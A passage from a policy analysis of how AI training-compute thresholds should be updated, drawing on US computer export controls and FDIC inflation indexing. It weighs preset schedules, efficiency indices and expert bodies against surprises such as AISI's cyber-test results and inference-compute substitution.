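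### Export limits on computers

The United States has a long record of revising a computing threshold by decision. From the 1990s until 2006, it used a measure called MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, to limit exports of powerful computers. An exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above the threshold to countries such as China, India and Russia. At first, officials used a lower threshold for military buyers than for civilian ones.

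The export control threshold for high-performance computers rose from 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1992 to 190,000 by 2002, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002 and found that most of the increase came in the last two years of that period (*Export Controls*, 2002).

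| Revision | Threshold for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Threshold for military buyers (MTOPS) | Time since previous revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 3½ years |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 7 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 4 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 1 year |
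| February 2006 | New unit | New unit | 4 years |

An exporter could hardly have predicted the dates or sizes of these steps. In July 1999 President Clinton told his advisers to recommend updates every six months, and for a while revisions came roughly that often. But no law required this, and under his successor the threshold stayed at 190,000 MTOPS for four years.

A 1997 law complicated the timing by also requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above a separate level, even if they didn't need a licence. The President could raise the licence threshold for civilian buyers immediately, but a new notification level took effect only six months after he had justified it to Congress. From February 2000, a company could sell a 15,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China without a licence, but it had to keep notifying the government of such sales for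 another year. The notification level rose to only 12,500 MTOPS in August 2000 and to 28,000 in February 2001, a date given in GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

Exporters had waited six months for the level of 28,000, which lasted only a few weeks. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) raised it to 85,000 from 20 March.

Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, called the waiting periods for revised computer export rules "too lengthy" and asked for 30 days. The trade association CCIA (2000) wanted Congress to abolish or drastically shorten the 180-day wait. In July 2000 the Senate voted 86 to 11 to cut it to 60 days, according to *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000), and the change became law that October. Computer companies wanted less notice because every revision relaxed the rules. AI developers would presumably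 ask for more notice if revisions lowered their thresholds.

Large computer makers could also predict the next threshold better than anyone else, because they helped to set it. Johnson (2000) told senators in *Export Controls*, testimony for GAO, that officials had relaxed the limits based on what manufacturers said their next mass-produced processors would be. The 2002 revision began with a letter from an industry coalition. Officials justified it by predicting that computers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, but when GAO contacted the ten companies that the government had named, only one was making them. A body's decisions can be quite predictable for the companies it listens to, but much less so for small or foreign ones.

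In the 2006 revision, officials replaced MTOPS, which experts had called outdated for years, with a measure called weighted teraflops and set the threshold at 0.75. Exporters had to recalculate the rating of every product. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) notes that the government had licensed 29 computers, with extensive conditions, since the 2002 revision. Under the new threshold, 28 of them would not have needed a licence.

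### Bank thresholds tied to consumer prices

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank regulator that insures deposits, chose to update thresholds by formula partly to help companies plan. Many of its rules apply only to banks above a certain size in dollars. As prices rise, small banks cross these thresholds without growing in real terms. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, proposed in July 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, raises several thresholds and ties most of them to a consumer price index.

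The FDIC's thresholds will rise every two years, or sooner if prices go up by more than 8%. The first automatic change is due on 1 October 2027. It will use price data up to August of that year, which the statistics office normally publishes in mid-September, so banks will learn the exact number only about two weeks before it takes effect. They can still plan, because they know the date in advance and can estimate the number closely. If a bank expects inflation of 2% a year and it turns out to be 4%, its forecast will be only about 4% too low after two years. Over the same period, the 3× and 6× estimates of yearly gains in AI efficiency lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of four.

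The FDIC received more than 100 comment letters, mostly from community banks and mostly supportive. Some commenters objected that automatic changes would be complex and unpredictable, and one argued that a bank would struggle to predict a year ahead whether it would cross a threshold. The FDIC replied that a fixed timetable gives banks more certainty. That seems right for thresholds tied to consumer prices, but the objection would be much stronger if the thresholds were tied to a volatile index.

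The FDIC also considered changing thresholds only when inflation would have raised them to preset amounts. Banks would know the next threshold but not when it would take effect. Some commenters liked this, but the FDIC rejected it because banks would have to keep watching inflation and the changes would come at irregular intervals. An AI regulator could use the same design, changing its threshold by a factor of three each time. If efficiency tripled each year, a change would come every twelve months, and if it rose sixfold, about every seven months. A company that knew the next threshold and had a year's notice of each change might prefer this to an annual recalculation that could give any result.

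Several commenters wanted the FDIC to tie its thresholds to the growth of the economy or of the banking industry instead. The FDIC answered that figures for economic output are often revised after publication and that a few large banks could dominate an industry measure. It also said that many of its rules are meant for banks of a certain size, not for a fixed share of the industry. Dominance by a few companies would be a worse problem for an AI threshold tied to the largest training run, because a single company's run would set it.

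### Notice and protection for runs already begun

A body can offer companies most of the predictability of a formula. A law could allow the body to change the threshold only on 1 July every second year, except in emergencies, and require it to announce the new number twelve months earlier. Companies would then always know the threshold at least a year ahead. The body could also publish a forecast of later thresholds. The US Federal Reserve similarly publishes its officials' projections of interest rates, which they are free to depart from.

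The model clause described earlier makes it rather hard for companies to plan ahead, because an override adopted in mid-December would give them less than three weeks' notice. Moving the start date to 1 July would give them six more months, but if efficiency triples each year, the ceiling would be about 1.7 times too high by the time it took effect. Drafters who trust their estimate of that rate could correct for this by setting the ceiling lower from the start.

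A company also needs to know what happens to a training run already under way when the ceiling falls. Suppose it starts a 70-day run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP on 1 December, when the ceiling is 10^25, and on 1 January the ceiling drops to 3.3 × 10^24. The run has already used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so without a transition rule the company would break the law by continuing, and arguably would have broken it already.

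A sensible transition rule would apply the ceiling in force on the day a run began, if the company had declared the run's size in advance and finished within, say, six months. Without such limits, a company could start a small run before every deadline and keep extending it. Drafters should also specify whether later post-training counts as part of the protected run. When a threshold rises, companies need a different kind of relief. The FDIC, for example, lets supervisors exempt a bank from a duty if the next adjustment is likely to release it anyway.

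The safety objection to long notice is that companies may rush to train large models before the limit falls. If a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP is due to fall to a third of that in a year, each company has a reason to train its largest permitted model before the deadline. By then efficiency may have tripled, so a run just below the old ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that needed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. The lower ceiling can't remove models that have already been trained. Exempting runs already under way strengthens the incentive, because a company then only has to start training before the deadline.

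A shortage of chips would limit the rush somewhat, because companies couldn't buy much new hardware with two months' notice. They could still switch the chips they own from other work to one last large run. Legislators could limit the rush further by protecting only runs that companies had registered before the announcement. None of this matters much for a reporting duty, since few companies would rearrange their training plans to avoid a report.

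Smaller steps would reduce the incentive to start training runs early. If the ceiling falls by a factor of three every January, a company that starts a run in December instead of January can make it three times as large. If the same fall is spread over twelve monthly steps, starting a month early allows a run only about 10% larger. A preset schedule can list the monthly ceilings years ahead, so companies could plan early and would gain little by hurrying. A body that must vote on every change can't realistically make twelve changes a year, although it could approve a whole year of steps in one vote.

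## How each method copes with surprises in AI progress

A preset schedule is easy to plan around because it does not change in response to AI research, but this is a weakness when progress is faster or slower than forecast.

Drafters should prepare for four kinds of surprise: a jump in algorithmic efficiency that the index captures, a jump that it does not capture, a slowdown in progress, and a new source of capability that makes training compute a poor guide to danger.

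Suppose a ban starts with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and its drafters expect efficiency to triple each year. The table shows how far the ceiling would be from the right level after one year. The preset schedule divides the ceiling by three, and a body that can't agree leaves it at 10^24. The last column follows the model clause, which limits each year's change to a factor of four but lets the parties vote for another number.

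| What happens in the first year | Right ceiling (FLOP) | Preset schedule | Efficiency index | Body | Index with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rises tenfold and officials measure it correctly | 10^23 | 3.3 times too high | Right | Right if members agree, otherwise 10 times too high | Right if the override passes, otherwise 2.5 times too high |
| Efficiency rises tenfold but officials measure a doubling | 10^23 | 3.3 times too high | 5 times too high | Right if members learn of the jump and agree, otherwise 10 times too high | Right if members learn of the jump and the override passes, otherwise 5 times too high |
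| Efficiency doesn't rise | 10^24 | 3 times too low | Right | Right, even in a deadlock | Right |
| Efficiency doubles, and extra computation while answering can replace 99% of training compute | 5 × 10^21 | 67 times too high | 100 times too high | 200 times too high unless members act | 100 times too high unless members act |

When the index misses a jump, the preset schedule does better than the index, because the drafters' old forecast happened to be more accurate than the new measurement. A deadlocked body does worst except in a slowdown, when leaving the ceiling alone is correct. In the last row, even a body that agrees can't solve the problem by lowering the ceiling. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100 chips could perform 5 × 10^21 operations in under four days, so inspectors couldn't enforce a ceiling that low. The body would have to limit something other than training compute.

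### When efficiency jumps

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a near-frontier model that anyone could download. Scher and colleagues estimate its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25. They estimate about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, another near-frontier model, which OpenAI released that August. In the EU, general-purpose models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP have lighter duties, such as documentation and respect for copyright, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

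An efficiency index could have covered these models if officials had measured the efficiency gain well. Dividing the EU's 2023 threshold by three after a year would have lowered it to 3.3 × 10^24 by the time R1 appeared, low enough to cover both models. If officials had measured only a twofold gain, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, too high to cover R1. A frontier-relative threshold would have risen with the largest training run, moving further above both models even though their capabilities were close to those of the leading ones. The Commission's power to designate individual models is useful in such cases.

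### When the tests stop registering progress

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Like METR, it estimates the length of task that a model can complete, but it requires success on 80% of attempts instead of half. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

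A preset schedule based on the November estimate would have been out of date within three months. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

A formula tied to AISI's tests would soon have had a different problem. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. A better model could hardly have scored higher, so the formula would have shown progress stalling just as it was speeding up.

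AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a task length. If testers keep the limit, an index based on such tests will therefore understate what the latest models can do, and if they remove it, they may be unable to calculate the index.

Capabilities can improve noticeably without a new release. When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that no model had fully compromised before, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator that tested each model only once would miss this kind of improvement.

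AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security and no planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. But on 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June, never solved it.

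The result should be discounted somewhat. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error gave the Astra models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no defenders were watching the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

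Separate tests point to a real jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of cyberattack tasks, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On another set of tests, which used real software and hardware, the success rate on the easiest challenges rose from 14% to 63%, but neither model solved any of the hardest.

A body of experts would probably not have foreseen this jump, since AISI didn't. It could still have responded once the results were available, without waiting for an index to reflect them. But officials may learn of the next jump late. The business news site Inc. Russia reports that on 30 November, AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. During those months, a body's decisions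 and a measured index would both be out of date.

### When progress slows down

Progress in frontier capabilities has not slowed for long since governments began setting these thresholds. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI's December report found no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow. But AISI's letter to the prime minister mentions factors that could slow AI progress in general, including shortages of computing power and new training data. AI systems may also struggle to interpret ambiguous research results, which would limit how much they can speed up AI research.

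A preset schedule copes worst with a slowdown. If efficiency rises only 1.5-fold a year, a ceiling that falls to a third of its level each year will be eight times too low after three years. It would then ban models less capable than those the treaty allowed at the start. A measured index would automatically slow the ceiling's fall, and a body could postpone its next cut.

Officials can also mistake a change in methods for a slowdown. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers had found a way to improve their models besides enlarging training runs. But someone who watched only the year's largest training run, which shrank in 2024 in Kumar and Manning's data, might have thought that AI progress had stalled. A formula would need a second index to distinguish such a change from a real slowdown, whereas a body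 could test the new models and ask developers what had changed.

### When capability comes from somewhere else

Reasoning models get part of their ability from inference compute, the computation a model performs each time it responds to a request. A threshold on training compute doesn't count it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how far one kind of compute can replace the other without lowering performance.

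| Type of ability | Increase in answering compute | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most abilities | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The increases are relative to a baseline that depends on the size of the model. If a developer balances model size and training data in the usual way, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a baseline of about 10^11 operations per request. Spending 10^14 instead, a thousand times as much, could let it match a model trained with about 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore treat it as above the EU's threshold of 10^25. (Their own example uses 10^15 operations and calls this an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

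These estimates come from a 2023 study, done before companies trained models specifically to reason. In some of the experiments, a model produced many answers and the researchers counted only the best. In one coding test, using a thousand times more compute to answer helped more than using a hundred times more compute in training. Reasoning models may benefit more or less from extra compute when answering, so drafters shouldn't write these estimates into law.

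The compute a model uses to answer is also hard to write into a threshold, because it can change with every request. The same model might be below the threshold when it answers a simple question and above it when a customer pays for a day's work. A regulator could fix a standard budget for testing, but the results would depend heavily on the budget. In its more elaborate tests, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the higher limit.

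Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that cost may limit the problem, since using more computation for every answer makes it expensive to serve many customers. This is much less reassuring when the user is an attacker, who may need only one successful answer. Engadget reports that a typical Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

Distillation is another source of capability. A company could train a large model, keep it private and sell a smaller model distilled from it. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that distillation can cut the compute needed for the smaller model about tenfold, so they suggest a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. A lower threshold is easier to put in a law than a limit on answering compute, because officials can ask how a developer made a model before it goes on sale. But the private model should already have triggered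 the EU's duties if its training exceeded the ordinary threshold, so officials also need to check for models that companies never release.

### What a delay costs

A body can change what the law counts, but how much this helps depends on how soon it acts. If capability doubles every d months and a decision takes L months, capability grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d)

AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete has doubled every 4 to 4.2 months since late 2024. With d = 4, the growth is:

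| Procedure | Delay (months) | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change, if it took thirty days to approve | 1 | 1.2× |
| EU delegated act, objection stage only | 3 to 6 | 1.7× to 2.8× |
| Annual review, for a jump just after the last one | 12 | 8× |
| Model clause without an override, for a jump just after the September measurement | 15 | 13× |
| EU debate over its threshold, from July 2025 to November 2026 | 16 | 16× |
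| California's procedure, for a jump just after the annual report | 24 | 64× |

The growth factors show how much models change while officials decide, using task length as a proxy for capability. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Part of the growth also comes from larger training runs, which would still be above the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that should have been lowered twelve months ago is three times too high, not eight.

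The MIRI draft does better than its row suggests, because the Director-General's emergency changes apply immediately and the thirty days come afterwards. California does worst. If AI progress jumped in January 2027, just after one report, the response would have to wait for the next report and then for a bill, which would normally take effect in January 2029.

The model clause also needs a faster way to lower the ceiling. If a jump happens on 2 November, the technical body has just missed its deadline for declaring exceptional circumstances, and the ceiling can't reflect the jump until 1 January fourteen months later. By then, task length would have grown about elevenfold. Drafters could let the technical body lower the ceiling immediately for 90 days at any time of year. A majority of the parties could extend the cut until the next annual change; otherwise, the ceiling would return to that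 year's formula result.

### Whether a body changes the measure in time

Supporters of bodies argue that they handle surprises better because they can change the measure as well as the threshold. Drafters of a formula have to choose the measure in advance, and a formula written in 2023 would almost certainly have left out the compute a model uses to answer. As Heim and Koessler note, Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, as well as move its threshold. It could, for example, add a test that gives every model a large compute budget for answering.

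AISI's record shows that experts can adapt quickly. It nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and after models solved its older simulated networks, it built harder ones in the same year. According to Engadget, the NCSC responded to the December results by telling organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. But AISI only had to publish findings and the NCSC only had to give advice, so neither needed governments to agree on a binding rule.

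Bodies with legal powers have been much slower. There is no sign that the Commission had added answering compute to its measure by November 2026, 26 months after o1 appeared. American officials kept using MTOPS to control computer exports for years after experts called it outdated. Heim and Koessler thought officials should check at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs updating, but none of the procedures in the table requires this.

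Experts can also be wrong about which changes matter. In August 2024, a month before o1's release, Heim and Koessler thought improvements made after pre-training were unlikely to let a model catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute, but they suggested a safety margin of about tenfold in case those methods improved. If extra compute spent on answering can be worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, that margin was too small. A technical body in 2024 might well have made the same mistake, but unlike a formula, it could have corrected the mistake once the evidence changed.

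Defenders of formulas reply that a formula keeps updating the threshold while a body is deadlocked. Suppose that the EU had started lowering its threshold by a factor of three a year, to match efficiency gains, when o1 appeared. By November 2026, the threshold would have fallen by a factor of about 11, to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, without a vote. It would then cover many efficient models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. However, some capable models could still fall below it. If a hundredfold saving is possible, a developer could train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and use extra compute when answering to match one trained with 5 × 10^25.

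The formula is therefore most useful as a fallback while the body considers whether to change the measure. This works only if the body has the power to change it. The model clause lets the body propose another threshold but not another way of counting, so drafters should extend the override to counting rules and test budgets.

The rules could also require an explanation whenever the index and the tests disagree. For example, if measured efficiency only doubles in a year but task length grows eightfold without a matching increase in training compute, the body would have to investigate and report within 60 days. That wouldn't force governments to agree, but they could no longer assume that the index was working.

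### Which mistakes governments can undo

If a ban's ceiling is too high, a developer can legally train a dangerous model, and lowering the ceiling afterwards won't remove that model. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. AISI thinks cyber capabilities comparable to those of the Astra models may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

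If the ceiling is too low, people go without useful models until governments raise it. That loss can be serious, especially in medicine, but governments can usually end it. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because they think setting them too high would do far more damage.

A simple calculation shows how much this difference should affect the ceiling. Suppose each order of magnitude by which the ceiling is too high costs h, and each order of magnitude by which it is too low costs b. Let P be the probability that the right ceiling is lower than the one chosen. Raising the ceiling slightly adds a cost in proportion to h × P and saves one in proportion to b × (1 − P). The expected cost is lowest when these are equal, which gives

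P = b / (b + h)

If both errors are equally harmful, P is one half, so officials should choose the middle of their estimates. Suppose the middle estimate is 10^24 FLOP, with a normally distributed uncertainty of 0.43 orders of magnitude, the figure used earlier for the spread in efficiency estimates. If a ceiling that is too high is nine times as harmful as one that is too low, P is 10%, and the best ceiling is about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If an unexplained jump then doubles the uncertainty, the best ceiling falls to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, even though the middle estimate hasn't changed. For a ban, an unexplained surprise is therefore a reason to lower the ceiling temporarily while experts investigate.

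This caution has a limit, because a very low ceiling could make a major AI power leave the treaty. Governments might find its departure as hard to reverse as the release of a dangerous model.

If a threshold only triggers a duty to report, setting it too low mainly creates unnecessary paperwork, and officials can raise it the following year. Setting it too high can leave officials unaware of a new capability, though it doesn't itself permit anything dangerous that the law would otherwise ban. It therefore makes sense to keep a reporting threshold somewhat low after a surprise, if the regulator has enough staff to read the reports. Since companies may use their strongest models internally for months, reports should be due before internal use begins, not only at release.
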